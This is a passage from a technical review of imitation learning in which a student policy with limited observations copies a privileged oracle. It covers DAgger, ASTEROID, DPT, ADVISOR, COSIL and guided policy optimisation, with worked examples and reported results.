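A narrower view led to more collisions, but only by about 3 percentage points, even for a car that could see just 4 metres ahead. With the two circular views, the car left the road less often than with the full scene. Even with the full scene, the copying car collided in more than a fifth of scenarios, so most collisions probably had causes other than the restricted view, such as compounding error. Grislain and colleagues point out that the full recording also omits things human drivers notice, such as the sound of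 a horn.

The penalties helped in every case, even with the full scene, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that missing information was the problem. The off-road results fit that explanation better than the collision results do. The penalties reduced off-road driving by 1.1 points with the full scene and by up to 2.9 points with a restricted view, but they often reduced collisions less when the view was narrower.

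The cars' behaviour gives more direct support. Those trained with penalties braked hard when something came into view. In several scenarios the researchers watched, the human drivers had noticed the same hazards earlier and slowed smoothly. With the cone-shaped view, the car trained with penalties was safer than the car trained to copy the human drivers, even though it strayed further from their paths. It had learned a response to its limited view that the recordings did not contain.

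The effect was much clearer in a separate test on a 13-by-13 maze. A student that copied an expert with the same narrow view soon reached the highest possible return for that view, whereas one that copied an expert who always knew where the goal was never learned to search and so fell short of that return.

### When the gap is unavoidable, and when it closes

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that copying actions can fail even in a problem with a single decision and fairly informative observations. Let γ measure how informative the observations are, from 0 for useless to 1 for observations that identify the state. For any γ and any number ε between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which the copying student loses at least

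(1 − ε)(1 − γ) / 4

compared with the best student. This holds with unlimited data, whoever acts during training and for a wide range of loss functions.

In an example with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the hidden state is A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. A red light always comes on in state A and comes on half the time in state B, so the two states are equally likely after a red light. The reward is 1 for pressing button A in state A, 0.1 for pressing button B in state B, and 0 for pressing the wrong button. The oracle always presses the matching button, so after a red light the student copying it presses each button half the time, for an expected reward of 0.275. Always pressing button A then would give 0.5. Since the red light comes on in two thirds of episodes, the student loses 0.15 per episode on average, slightly more than the guaranteed minimum loss of 0.1125.

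The student has no information to gather in this problem. It loses because the oracle's actions show which button is correct in each state, but not that one state matters ten times as much as the other. Copying the oracle's values instead of its actions would solve the problem, since the average value is 0.5 for button A and 0.05 for button B. Assuming that uncertainty will soon disappear does no harm in problems with a single decision, because there is no later decision to distort.

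Cai and colleagues also identify a condition under which the gap closes, which they call the deterministic filter condition. It has two parts:

- The first observation determines the first state.
- After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state.

If both conditions hold, a student that keeps track of the state can always work out exactly which state it is in, even if no single later observation would be enough. Since only one hidden state is then possible, the student doesn't have to average over several and can do whatever the oracle does.

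The condition holds when the starting state is known and actions never have random effects, however poor the observations are. It also holds when no two states can produce the same observation, or when the recent observations and actions always identify the state. For example, two camera images in a row may show how fast an object is moving.

When the condition holds, training the student is simple. The oracle runs in the simulator, and the program records which state follows each combination of previous state, action and observation. These records form a decoder. After training, the student uses it to infer the current state, then applies the oracle's policy to that state. Cai and colleagues prove that the required number of episodes and computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the decoder makes any mistake in at most a fraction d of episodes, the student loses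 at most T · d, the same bound as for any student that closely matches its oracle.

Real robots rarely meet the condition exactly, because sensors are noisy and the world is partly random. But a hidden fact causes no gap if the oracle would do the same thing regardless of that fact. For example, if a walking robot can't tell gravel from grass, and the oracle walks the same way on both, the average of the oracle's actions is exactly right.

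### A test for a new problem

Before choosing this method, a designer can check whether the best student would ever need to take an action that the oracle would not take in any of the states the student still considers possible at that moment. If so, copying actions can't produce the best policy, because the oracle's average probability of taking that action across those states is zero. Neither more data nor DAgger will change that. Looking for the tiger, pressing the light switch, entering the code in Poisoned Doors and slowing down in fog are all examples.

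A student that copies values may still take an action that provides information, but for another reason, such as looking having a smaller penalty than waiting. A designer who plans to copy values should therefore also ask whether the student would ever have to give up reward to get information, and whether it could delay with a smaller penalty instead.

A student that copies the oracle can do worse than the best student even when the best student takes only actions the oracle might take. In the corridor, the best student takes only steps the oracle might have taken if the goal were on that side, but the copying student fails because it keeps changing direction. In Cai and colleagues' problem, the best student presses a button that the oracle often presses, but the copying student doesn't press it often enough. A designer can look for such cases by checking where a well-trained student still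 can't predict the oracle's action, and then working out how much a wrong guess there would harm performance.

The answer also depends on the student's sensors. Vuorio and colleagues describe a robot that learns to pick fruit by imitating people, who judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot that can only see should inspect a doubtful fruit from all sides, which the people never do. If the robot had a good enough sense of touch, it could copy them.

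## Can a student with memory learn to find out what the oracle knows?

A student that remembers its episode may be able to work out what the oracle knew and then act as the oracle would, because many hidden facts affect what the student can observe. For example, a robot that can't see a cube can still sense whether its gripper closed on anything, and each failed grasp rules out one place. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies problems of this kind, where the student can't copy the oracle at the start of an episode but becomes able to as it gathers evidence.

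Simply adding a record of past observations and actions to the student's input, then cloning the oracle as before, often makes the student worse. The recorded actions reflect what the oracle knew during training, because the oracle chose them. When the student acts on its own, the record contains its own actions, which don't carry that information.

### Five arms and a mistaken belief

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) introduced a small game that shows the effect numerically. Swamy and colleagues call their version the causal bandit. A slot machine has five arms, and in each episode the oracle knows which one is correct. Each pull produces a positive or negative signal, which is sometimes wrong. The student sees past pulls and signals but is never told which arm is correct.

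Suppose the oracle pulls the correct arm 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. A cloned student learns from the oracle's recorded episodes, in which an arm that was pulled is usually the correct one. If h is the history of pulls aᵢ and signals oᵢ, the share of recorded episodes with that history in which arm c is correct is

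p_off(c | h) ∝ Πᵢ π*(aᵢ | c) · P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

This is the off-policy posterior, and it is right for anyone watching the oracle. But when the student acts alone, it chooses its pulls without knowing c, so they are no evidence about c. The belief it should have is the on-policy posterior, which leaves out the first factor:

p_on(c | h) ∝ Πᵢ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

Now let the student pull arm 1 and get a negative signal.

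| | Weight if arm 1 is correct | Weight for each other arm | Belief in arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned student | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02 | 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69 |
| Student that gives its own pull no weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 / 3.4 = 0.06 |

Both started at 0.20. The negative signal has more than tripled the cloned student's confidence in the arm, so the student will probably pull it again. After a second pull and a second negative signal, the student's belief is 0.0324 / 0.034, or 0.95.

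This is latching, in which the student repeats its own past action because it mistakes that action for one the oracle chose. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion and give a simpler example, where one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. In the recordings, the oracle always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on these recordings picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

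More feedback may not help a cloned student that keeps pulling a wrong arm. Each pull multiplies the odds it gives that arm over the correct one by 0.9 / 0.025 = 36. A negative signal divides the odds by 4, and a false positive multiplies them by 4. Ten pulls produce about eight negative signals and two false positives, so the feedback divides the odds by 4⁶ = 4,096, while the pulls multiply them by 36¹⁰, about 3.7 quadrillion. The signal would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time to outweigh the pulls.

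Ortega and colleagues show sample runs of twenty pulls each, with an oracle that was right 60 per cent of the time and a signal that was right 75 per cent. Of the three students that counted their own pulls as evidence, one settled on the correct arm and two mostly pulled a wrong one. The three that didn't all ended on the correct arm.

Swamy and colleagues varied both error rates and ran each setting 100 times, for 2,000 pulls each time. The on-policy student matched the oracle whenever the signal carried any information. The off-policy student matched it in some regions and failed in others. The boundary between these regions was sharp, as one would expect if the outcome depends on which of two growing quantities grows faster. Where the off-policy student failed, it kept pulling its first arm and was right a fifth of the time. It did better with oracles that made more mistakes, because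 their pulls are weaker evidence. Both students computed their beliefs from the formulas above, so the experiment shows what perfect learning from each kind of data would produce, and trained networks could do worse.

### Labels on the student's own history

The remedy is to let the student act during training and ask the oracle what it would do, as DAgger does. The student's pulls then don't depend on the hidden arm. Among all the training episodes with the same history, each arm is correct as often as p_on implies, so the student learns

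π(a | h) = Σ_c p_on(c | h) · π*(a | c)

This is still an average of the oracle's actions, but the right belief now supplies the weights, and they shift as evidence comes in.

Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings alone are not enough. If the student picks a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with the student's action doesn't work either, because the hidden fact may have been different in that episode.

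Swamy and colleagues prove that labels on the student's own histories are enough when the hidden fact stays fixed for the episode and three conditions hold:

- The history eventually reveals whatever about the hidden fact affects the reward.
- The oracle could recover from any early mistake at a limited cost.
- The student can represent a policy whose error shrinks to zero as the history grows.

The student's average reward per step then approaches the oracle's as episodes get longer. For cloning, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from every step instead of depending only on the late ones. Swamy and colleagues use the example of a cliff to show that this bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a student that hasn't fallen yet steps over the edge at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate shrinks towards zero, but the chance that it falls within 99 steps is 99 per cent.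 Labels on the student's own histories give no guarantee in this example either, because the oracle can't undo the fall.

The result is weaker than it may seem. It concerns very long episodes, so a slow search that loses a lot of reward at the start does not affect it. The first condition also requires the evidence to arrive whatever the student does. In their proof for the bandit, Swamy and colleagues ensure this by having the student sometimes pull an arm it did not choose. A dark room with a light switch fails the condition, because a student that doesn't press the switch never sees the room.

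They also tested trained networks on two simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. On HalfCheetah, the student saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it learned the target after 200 steps. Giving a cloned student the last five steps of history lowered its average reward. A DAgger student given the same history had no sharp drop in reward, and it predicted the oracle's actions better late in the episode. The DAgger students trained on 180 or 225 episodes of their own in addition to the 25 recorded ones. Their lead over cloning may partly come from this extra data, but the extra data doesn't explain why memory hurt cloning and not DAgger.

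### Too much memory of past actions, or too little

Robot builders still struggle with this. *BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, and that adding a history often hurts. Another reason, according to *Workspace Models* (2026), is that robot datasets are usually too small to teach a network which parts of a long history matter. In self-driving, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples so that the network has to use other cues. This may reduce latching in practice, but Swamy and colleagues argue that no method without interaction can have a strong guarantee.

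Some newer students have the opposite fault and give their own past actions too little weight. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well a robot's last action predicts its next one, both for trained students and in human demonstrations. Students trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the people, which fits latching. Diffusion policies were 10 to 100 times less predictable, so they tended not to continue what they had begun. Training them to predict their past actions along with future ones brought them close to the human level and tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

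### Histories that contain no secrets

Another way to prevent latching is to train on histories that the oracle had no part in. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) does this with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT. For each training task, a program without access to the hidden fact, often one that acts at random, produces a history. The oracle then gives the best action for a separately chosen situation, and the network learns to predict that action from the history. In use, the history starts empty and fills with the network's own experience, while the network stays unchanged.

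Lee and colleagues call a history compliant if every action in it depends only on what an agent without privileged information could have observed. They prove that a slightly modified DPT performs posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) if the histories are compliant and the network fits its training data perfectly. The modified DPT then draws one hidden state at random from its current belief and acts as the oracle would if that state were true.

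For a single decision, drawing a hidden state from the belief and copying the oracle's action for it is the same as following the averaged policy from the previous section, because each action has the same probability. Memory makes this useful because the belief changes when a guess fails, and the next draw comes from the guesses that are left.

On new five-armed bandits, DPT did about as well as standard hand-designed exploration algorithms, although nobody had trained it to explore. In Dark Room, a ten-by-ten grid with a hidden goal, Lee and colleagues gave it random histories with an average return of 1.1, and it earned 61.5 on goals it had not trained on. When they mixed the best actions into the bandit histories, which breaks compliance, the trained network behaved differently.

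DPT's weakness is that it needs informative histories, which are hard to collect. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, note that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and that random behaviour rarely produces informative ones. For example, a four-legged robot that moves its joints at random hardly gets anywhere, so its histories contain little information about where a goal might be. DPT's success rate was close to zero when they tested it on this task.

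### Sticking to a guess

One pull is enough to test a guess in the bandit, but most tasks take many steps. Unless the student sticks to one guess for all of them, it wanders like the copying student in the corridor. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) recommends drawing one guess per episode and keeping it. If each end of a corridor is 10 steps from the start and an episode lasts 10 steps, an agent that does this always reaches an end and learns which end has the reward. An agent that draws a new guess at every step reaches an end only if all ten draws are the same, which happens on average once in 512 episodes.

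Poddar and colleagues explain plain DAgger's poor results in their experiments the same way. If the student walks some way towards door A, the oracle's label at each step points towards whichever door is correct in that episode. Across many episodes, the same walk gets labels pointing towards every door that is still possible, so the student learns to pick a door afresh at every step and keeps changing direction. A cloned student does better here because it treats its own first steps towards door A as if the oracle had taken them, and keeps going. Latching is useful within one attempt, but it does harm afterwards if the door turns out to be wrong, because the student can't learn from the mistake.

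This also helps to explain why DAgger with memory did well for Swamy and colleagues and badly for Poddar and colleagues. In Swamy and colleagues' bandit and running tasks, the student gets the evidence without a long detour, so it loses little by dithering.

### ASTEROID

A good student would therefore read its steps in the current attempt as if the oracle had taken them, and its finished attempts as its own. ASTEROID, the method of Poddar and colleagues, builds training data that has this form. The first student learns from the oracle's episodes alone, with no history. Then, in round k:

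1. The program draws a hidden state, and the current student acts under it for k episodes.
2. The oracle acts for one episode under the same hidden state.
3. The program stores the student's episodes as the history and the oracle's episode as the behaviour to predict.
4. A new student trains on all the data so far.

DAgger trains the student on what the oracle would do in the situations the student reached. ASTEROID instead uses the student's episodes only as context, and trains the student on what the oracle does along the oracle's own path.

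Poddar and colleagues work through the method on an example with three doors. The same door gives a reward of 1 in every episode until the program draws a new hidden state. The oracle always opens the rewarded door.

In round 0, the student has seen only the oracle's single episodes, in which each door is right a third of the time. It picks a door at random in every attempt and ignores the results of earlier ones.

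In round 1, this student tries one door, and then the oracle acts with the same door still correct. If the student tried A and won, the oracle always goes to A. If it tried A and lost, the oracle goes to B half the time and to C the other half. The new student learns to return to a winning door and, after a failure, to choose evenly between the other two.

In round 2, the student makes two attempts before the oracle acts. If it fails at A and then B, the correct door must be C, so every label is C.

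| Student | Success on 1st attempt | 2nd attempt | 3rd attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After round 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After round 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The student from round 1 falls short on the third attempt because it remembers only one episode and may return to the first door after two failures. The final student searches without retrying a door, even though the oracle it imitates has never searched.

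This works for the same reason DPT does. The student never sees the hidden state, so every history it produces is compliant, and the oracle's behaviour after such a history follows the correct belief about that state. A student that predicts this behaviour perfectly performs posterior sampling on the histories it encounters. It needs no data on histories it would never produce, such as one where it tries door A again after failing there twice.

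Many tasks consist of a single episode in which the hidden state can change. For these, the student acts up to a randomly chosen step, then the oracle takes over and finishes the episode. The student learns to predict the rest of the oracle's path from its own history up to the handover. The handovers tend to come later as the rounds progress, so the student gradually learns to use longer histories.

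### How errors grow over attempts

A trained student only approximates posterior sampling. Let ε be the average total variation distance between the student's choice of guess and the choice that posterior sampling would make, measured on the student's own histories. If each episode's return lies between 0 and 1 and a wrong guess affects only the episode it occurs in, Poddar and colleagues show that over K episodes

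student's regret ≤ regret of posterior sampling + εK

where regret is the total reward lost compared with knowing the hidden state from the start. For a student trained on a fixed set of histories, any earlier deviation can lead to an unfamiliar history, so its error in episode k can reach kε. The sum over K episodes is εK(K + 1)/2. With ε = 0.01 and 40 episodes, the two extra terms are 0.4 and 8.2.

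This is the same contrast as the earlier one between DAgger and cloning, but with episodes instead of steps. The same caution applies, because the two values of ε come from different histories. The proof also covers only tasks that repeat with a fixed hidden state, while several of the most impressive results come from single-episode tasks.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in eleven environments, including grids with hidden goals, mazes seen through a three-by-three window, searches for household objects in simulated homes, and robot arms with limited sensing. With the same number of attempts, it earned about twice the return of the methods they compared it with. On the robot tasks, it needed up to about 100 times fewer simulator steps than reinforcement learning, though training the oracles for those tasks had also taken about eight hours of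 reinforcement learning. On a five-by-five grid, reinforcement learning was competitive with ASTEROID.

In the hardest touch task, a simulated arm had to pick up a cube using only the forces on its fingers and its own last command. ASTEROID succeeded about 92 per cent of the time, and cloning with memory about 48 per cent. Cloning's rate was that high partly because some starting positions need little search. Plain DAgger did worse than cloning on the manipulation tasks.

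In one grid task, the student had to find a key and then a door. It sometimes came across the door first and got no reward, but in later episodes it found the key and went straight to the door. The method is less reliable when the hidden facts differ from those in training. In a navigation task where all the training goals were 0.7 units from the start, the student earned 99 per cent of the best return at that distance, 98 per cent at 0.75 and 41 per cent at 1.0.

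In the real-robot test, an arm had to pick up a cube from a 10-by-2-centimetre strip of table with its cameras off and no touch sensors. The only sign of a missed grasp was that the gripper closed all the way. ASTEROID's student kept trying new places, while the cloned student went astray after its first miss. Poddar and colleagues report a 40 per cent higher success rate than cloning, but each method had ten trials, so the difference is at most four successes.

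Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID's student with Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled a simulated arm by writing short programs. The task was to find a peg with a wrist camera and insert it into a hole. The student succeeded about 78 per cent of the time and Claude about 50 per cent. They conclude that such models still lack the ability to explore, but their figures give limited support for this. With full information, Claude succeeded about 65 per cent of the time and the oracle about 90 per cent. Claude therefore did 15 percentage points worse without that information, while the student ended 12 points below its oracle. Most of the gap between Claude and the student seems to come from a difference in skill at handling the peg.

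### What posterior sampling never tries

Posterior sampling is a good way to search when the best way to test a guess is to act on it, but Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the best possible policy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* describes a gambler with too little time to try every arm. He should stay with the best arm he has found, but posterior sampling keeps testing others that might be slightly better.

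It also doesn't account for the harm a wrong guess can do. In the Tiger-Treasure problem, the student still opens a door at random on its first attempt, and memory can help only on the second, if the tiger stays behind the same door. Poddar and colleagues warn that their students may explore unsafely and suggest adding explicit safety limits.

The most serious gap concerns actions the oracle would never take. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) gives an example with K ordinary actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. An extra action always gives a reward below 1, but the amount shows which ordinary action is the good one. With K = 100, a sensible agent takes the extra action once and then always chooses the good one. Posterior sampling never takes the extra action, because it is not the best action in any hidden state. Instead, it tries the ordinary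 actions one by one and needs 50.5 attempts on average to find the good one.

An oracle that already knows the answer never acts just to find it out, so ASTEROID's data contains no examples of such actions. The robot arm could find the cube because the oracle's normal behaviour, reaching for a place and closing the gripper, also tests whether the cube is there. But the oracle never presses a light switch, so a longer memory doesn't help the student learn to press one. Poddar and colleagues suggest training a second policy on top of the student to learn such actions, but have not tried it.

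## What can be done when the oracle is flawed or impossible to follow?

An oracle can be a bad teacher for two reasons. It may act badly even with all its information, like a route planner that always takes a needless detour, or it may act well but in a way that no student could reproduce from its own observations. A designer can tell these faults apart by measuring how well the oracle does by itself. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports a drone experiment in which every oracle succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, but students that learned from such oracles through DAgger succeeded only 8 per cent of the time. These oracles avoided obstacles that the student's camera often didn't show.

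Both faults have remedies, but most of them require a reward, and avoiding reward design was one of the main reasons to imitate an oracle.

### Improving on a weak oracle

A student that copies its oracle's actions also copies any consistent fault in them. It can do better if it learns the value of each action instead. Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe does this by teaching the student how well the oracle would do if it took over after each action. Suppose the oracle always turns left at a junction and takes 14 minutes to reach its goal, but would take only 10 if something made it turn right. A student that learns these times will turn right, while one that copies the oracle's actions will turn left.

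Such a student can't do worse than its oracle if it sees everything the oracle sees and predicts the costs correctly. Let Q\*(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the oracle continue, and let V\*(s) be the cost if the oracle acts from the start. The difference in total cost is

J(student) − J(oracle) = Σₜ E[ Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) − V\*(sₜ) ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the states the student reaches and the actions it takes. The student always picks the action with the lowest Q\*, which is never above V\*, so no term in the sum is positive.

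The improvement is limited to one step at a time. Suppose the road on the right has a gate that leads to the goal in 6 minutes, but the oracle never uses it and takes 20 minutes to go round. The label for turning right is then 20, so the student turns left and never finds the gate. Repeating the process with the improved student as the new oracle can uncover more distant improvements, but that is a form of reinforcement learning. With a privileged oracle, value labels can also make waiting seem better than looking, as in the Tiger-Treasure problem.

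Value labels also take a lot of work to collect. In the basic version of AggreVaTe, the oracle has to finish an episode to produce one label, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. AggreVaTe also needs a cost for each outcome. A planner already has these costs, but if the oracle is a person, somebody has to specify them.

### Following the oracle only where the student can

Another approach is to train the student on both the oracle's labels and a reward, and let the situation decide which counts for more. ADVISOR, which Weihs and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises

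w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement-learning loss)

with a separate weight w for each situation. To set it, the method trains an auxiliary policy, a second output of the student's network that only learns to copy the oracle and never acts. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle's choice and the auxiliary policy's prediction, the weight is

w = exp(−α · D)

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. For an oracle that always picks one definite action, this simplifies to w = p^α, where p is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action. In Poisoned Doors, the auxiliary policy can do no better than give each of the three free doors a probability of 1/3. With α = 4, the weight is then 1/81, so the reward almost entirely determines which door the student learns to choose. If the auxiliary policy predicts the oracle's action with probability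 0.99, the weight is 0.96 and the student mostly imitates.

In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR's student learned the best policy and scored 1, while neither imitation nor reinforcement learning alone scored above 0. Trial and error didn't find the ten-symbol code, so the student probably learned it from the oracle's labels after the reward had taught it to choose the first door. Those labels are predictable because the code never changes.

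Weihs and colleagues also tested oracles with the first fault. In a grid crossed by rivers of lava, the oracle gave random directions whenever the student was close to the goal. Imitation scored 0.02 out of 1, the best fixed or sequential combination of imitation and reinforcement learning scored 0.74, and ADVISOR scored 0.94. In a larger grid with walls instead of lava, the same three scores were 0.05, 0.18 and 0.31, so ADVISOR only partly made up for the faulty oracle.

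The next experiments used two standard navigation tasks in realistic simulated homes. The student had to reach a given point in one task and find an object of a given type in the other. The oracle knew the shortest path. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Task and stage of training | Reward only | Imitation only | Fixed mixture | ADVISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point, after 10% of training | 54.7 | 35.5 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
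| Reach a point, at the end | 79.0 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 88.2 |
| Find an object, after 10% of training | 11.1 | 8.8 | 11.7 | 22.7 |
| Find an object, at the end | 31.6 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 29.9 |

A student has to search to find an object, but an oracle that already knows the object's position never demonstrates searching. On this task, the oracle's labels helped early in training, but by the end the student that learned only from the reward succeeded slightly more often than the one that used the labels.

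The weight depends on whether the oracle is predictable, not on whether it is right. Random directions are unpredictable, so ADVISOR ignores them. If the oracle always made the same mistake, the auxiliary policy would learn to predict it, the weight would approach 1, and the student would copy the mistake. The same happens when a good oracle's action is easy to predict but wrong for the student. For example, a driver in clear weather mostly keeps a steady speed, so a student driving in fog would get a high weight for imitating a speed that is too fast for fog.

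At the other extreme, the oracle may be unpredictable almost everywhere. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) found that ADVISOR worked well on a simulated four-legged robot when the student saw everything the oracle saw. When the student saw less, ADVISOR did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, so the effort of training the oracle was wasted.

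ADVISOR needs a complete task reward, and a fault in that reward does the most harm where the oracle has the least influence. The designer must also choose α. Weihs and colleagues searched over values from 4 to 32 for the small tasks, and used 10 and 20 for navigation and 0.01 for a task with several cooperating agents.

Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, combine the two sources differently. Their method, COSIL, subtracts a penalty from the student's reward at each step:

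reward − α · D(oracle, student)

The student therefore gains from reaching situations where it can agree with the oracle, which are often those where it has learned what the oracle knows. In one of their tasks, a car must reach a green flag that may be at either end of a track, and it can learn which end only by first driving to a blue flag. The oracle heads straight for the green flag. Once the student has visited the blue flag, it can do the same without a penalty, so the penalty encourages it to visit the blue flag first.

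In four training runs per method, COSIL did considerably better than ADVISOR on this task and two others, and about as well on three more. COSIL adjusts α automatically to keep the average disagreement near a target, but the designer must choose that target, and Nguyen and colleagues searched for a good value separately for each task.

### Training an oracle that the student can follow

Both of these methods leave the oracle as it is, but if the oracle is a trained policy, the designer can change it instead. An early method that does this is adaptive asymmetric DAgger (A2D), by Warrington and colleagues. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the student acts, reinforcement learning improves the oracle on the student's episodes, and the student copies the oracle. The oracle therefore learns from the rewards that follow each action when the student, rather than the oracle, continues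 the episode. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, A2D can't use a fixed oracle such as a planner or a person, and the student gets little help until the oracle has learned something.

Messikommer and colleagues make the student's difficulties part of the oracle's reward. They start from a bound on imitation which says that the student's loss of return is at most proportional to the square root of its average disagreement with the oracle. Most methods reduce the disagreement by changing the student. Theirs also trains the oracle on

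r − λ · D(oracle, student)

where r is the task reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the oracle away from situations where the student can't follow it, and a second term in the training loss pulls the oracle's actions directly towards the student's.

Computing the penalty at every step would normally require a camera image at every step, because the student acts on images. To avoid this, a third network learns to predict the student's actions from the oracle's inputs. Training then repeats three phases:

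1. The oracle acts and receives the reward with the penalty, while the simulator renders images for only some of the episodes.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the oracle.
3. The student learns to match the oracle on the episodes with images, and the third network learns to match the student.

In one small maze, for example, the oracle can tell safe cells from lava but the student cannot. An oracle trained without the penalty walked through the maze, and students that copied it failed. With the penalty, the oracle learned to walk around the outside, and its student reached the goal in every test.

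The other two tests used cameras. A drone had to follow a commanded velocity past four pillars, and a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own view of the handle. The table gives the average success rate over three training runs for the drone and five for the drawer.

| Training method | Drone | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5 | 16 |
| DAgger | 8 | 34 |
| COSIL | 30 | 56 |
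| Shared final layer, ordinary oracle | 38 | 61 |
| Shared final layer, student-informed oracle | 46 | 88 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because in both, the student and oracle share the layer that turns internal features into actions, and the student learns to match the oracle's features. This setup accounts for most of the drone's improvement over DAgger. Changing the oracle added 27 percentage points for the drawer and 8 for the drone, which is less than the variation between the drone's runs with the ordinary oracle.

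The oracles' behaviour is clearer evidence that the penalty worked. With the penalty, the average angle between the drone's camera and its direction of flight fell from 63 to 32 degrees, so the student could see where it was going. One of the arm's oracles learned to grip the handle from above, and another lowered part of the arm to keep the handle in view.

The method still requires the oracle's full reward design. The drone's reward has terms for progress, changes in command, fast rotation and two kinds of crash. But nobody had to write a term for pointing the camera forward, which a designer might otherwise have added.

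The penalty measures only how much the student and the oracle disagree, regardless of how much harm the disagreement does. In the Tiger-Treasure problem, an oracle that opens the correct door immediately earns 10, but the student can only guess between the doors, so D is log 2, or about 0.69. An oracle that looks first earns 9, and the student can copy everything it does. Looking is better for the oracle only if 10 − 0.69λ is less than 9, so λ must be above about 1.44. If the designer sets λ too low, the oracle never looks and the student opens doors at random. The threshold is the same whether the student loses 100 points to the tiger or 1.

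### Keeping the oracle one step ahead

Guided policy optimisation, the method of Li and colleagues, also trains both policies together but ties the oracle more tightly to the student. In its ideal form, each round has four steps:

1. The oracle acts, and the program records its episodes.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the oracle slightly.
3. The student learns to copy the improved oracle.
4. The program resets the oracle to the student's policy, so that it again acts identically in all situations that look the same to the student.

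The last step keeps the oracle from acting in ways the student can't imitate. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two doors, one of which is correct. The correct door gives a reward of 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one, and both cases are equally likely. An ordinary oracle always opens the correct door, so a student that copies it without knowing which door is correct has to guess, and its average reward is 0.75. Always opening the left door would give an average reward of 1.

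In an idealised version with a step size of 1, the update multiplies the oracle's odds of choosing the left door by e² when left is correct and divides them by e when right is correct. The student can't tell the two cases apart, so it settles on the geometric mean of the oracle's odds. This multiplies the student's previous odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After the reset, the oracle starts from the same odds as the student. After ten rounds, odds that began at 1 to 1 are about 148 to 1 in favour of the left door. The student only copies the oracle, but the larger reward moves the oracle further in one direction than the other, and averaging doesn't cancel the difference.

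The method can also teach the student to gather information. Suppose opening the correct door gives a reward of 1 and looking reduces the reward by 0.1. For a student that doesn't know which door is correct, opening one is worth 0.5 on average. Looking is worth 0.9 once the student has learned to use what it sees. Since the oracle starts each round as a copy of the student, its experience of looking includes this benefit. In the experiments, every version of the method, including one in which the student learned only by imitation, learned the best policy for both door problems.

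Li and colleagues prove that, if each step is exact, the student's policy changes just as it would if the student were trained directly with a standard form of reinforcement learning. So the method doesn't aim at a better policy than reinforcement learning. Its advantage is that the noisy part of learning, working out which actions led to reward, happens in a policy with full information, and the student has an easier prediction problem.

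Resetting the oracle exactly to match the student is impractical with neural networks, so the practical versions of guided policy optimisation pull the oracle back only when it differs too much from the student. They also train the student partly with reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues tested them on simulated robots, giving the students noisy readings and no joint velocities. The two main versions generally did best, ahead of reinforcement learning with a privileged critic. A version of A2D generally ranked below them. Methods that trained the oracle first did well on only two of the robots, and their performance fell quickly as noise increased.

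The method can fail if the allowed difference between the oracle and the student is too large. In a hard card-counting task, the student's memory network couldn't retain everything it needed, the oracle came to behave in ways the student couldn't imitate, and both main versions of the method did worse than plain reinforcement learning. The method also uses the task reward throughout training, so it doesn't remove the need to design one.

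### Keeping the privileged information in the critic

A designer can also give the privileged information to a critic instead of training an oracle for the student to imitate. Many reinforcement learning methods train both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the return that will follow each action. Only the actor, here the student, is needed after training, so the critic can use information that the actor won't have.

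Unlike the value labels in AggreVaTe, this critic predicts what happens if the student, rather than the oracle, continues. Its predictions are therefore not based on the assumption that the student will know where the tiger is at the next step.

In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm this way in simulation. The critic received the exact positions and speeds of the arm and a block, while the actor received images with depth. They then ran the actor on a real arm five times for each task.

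| Training method | Pick up the block | Push it forward | Move it to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
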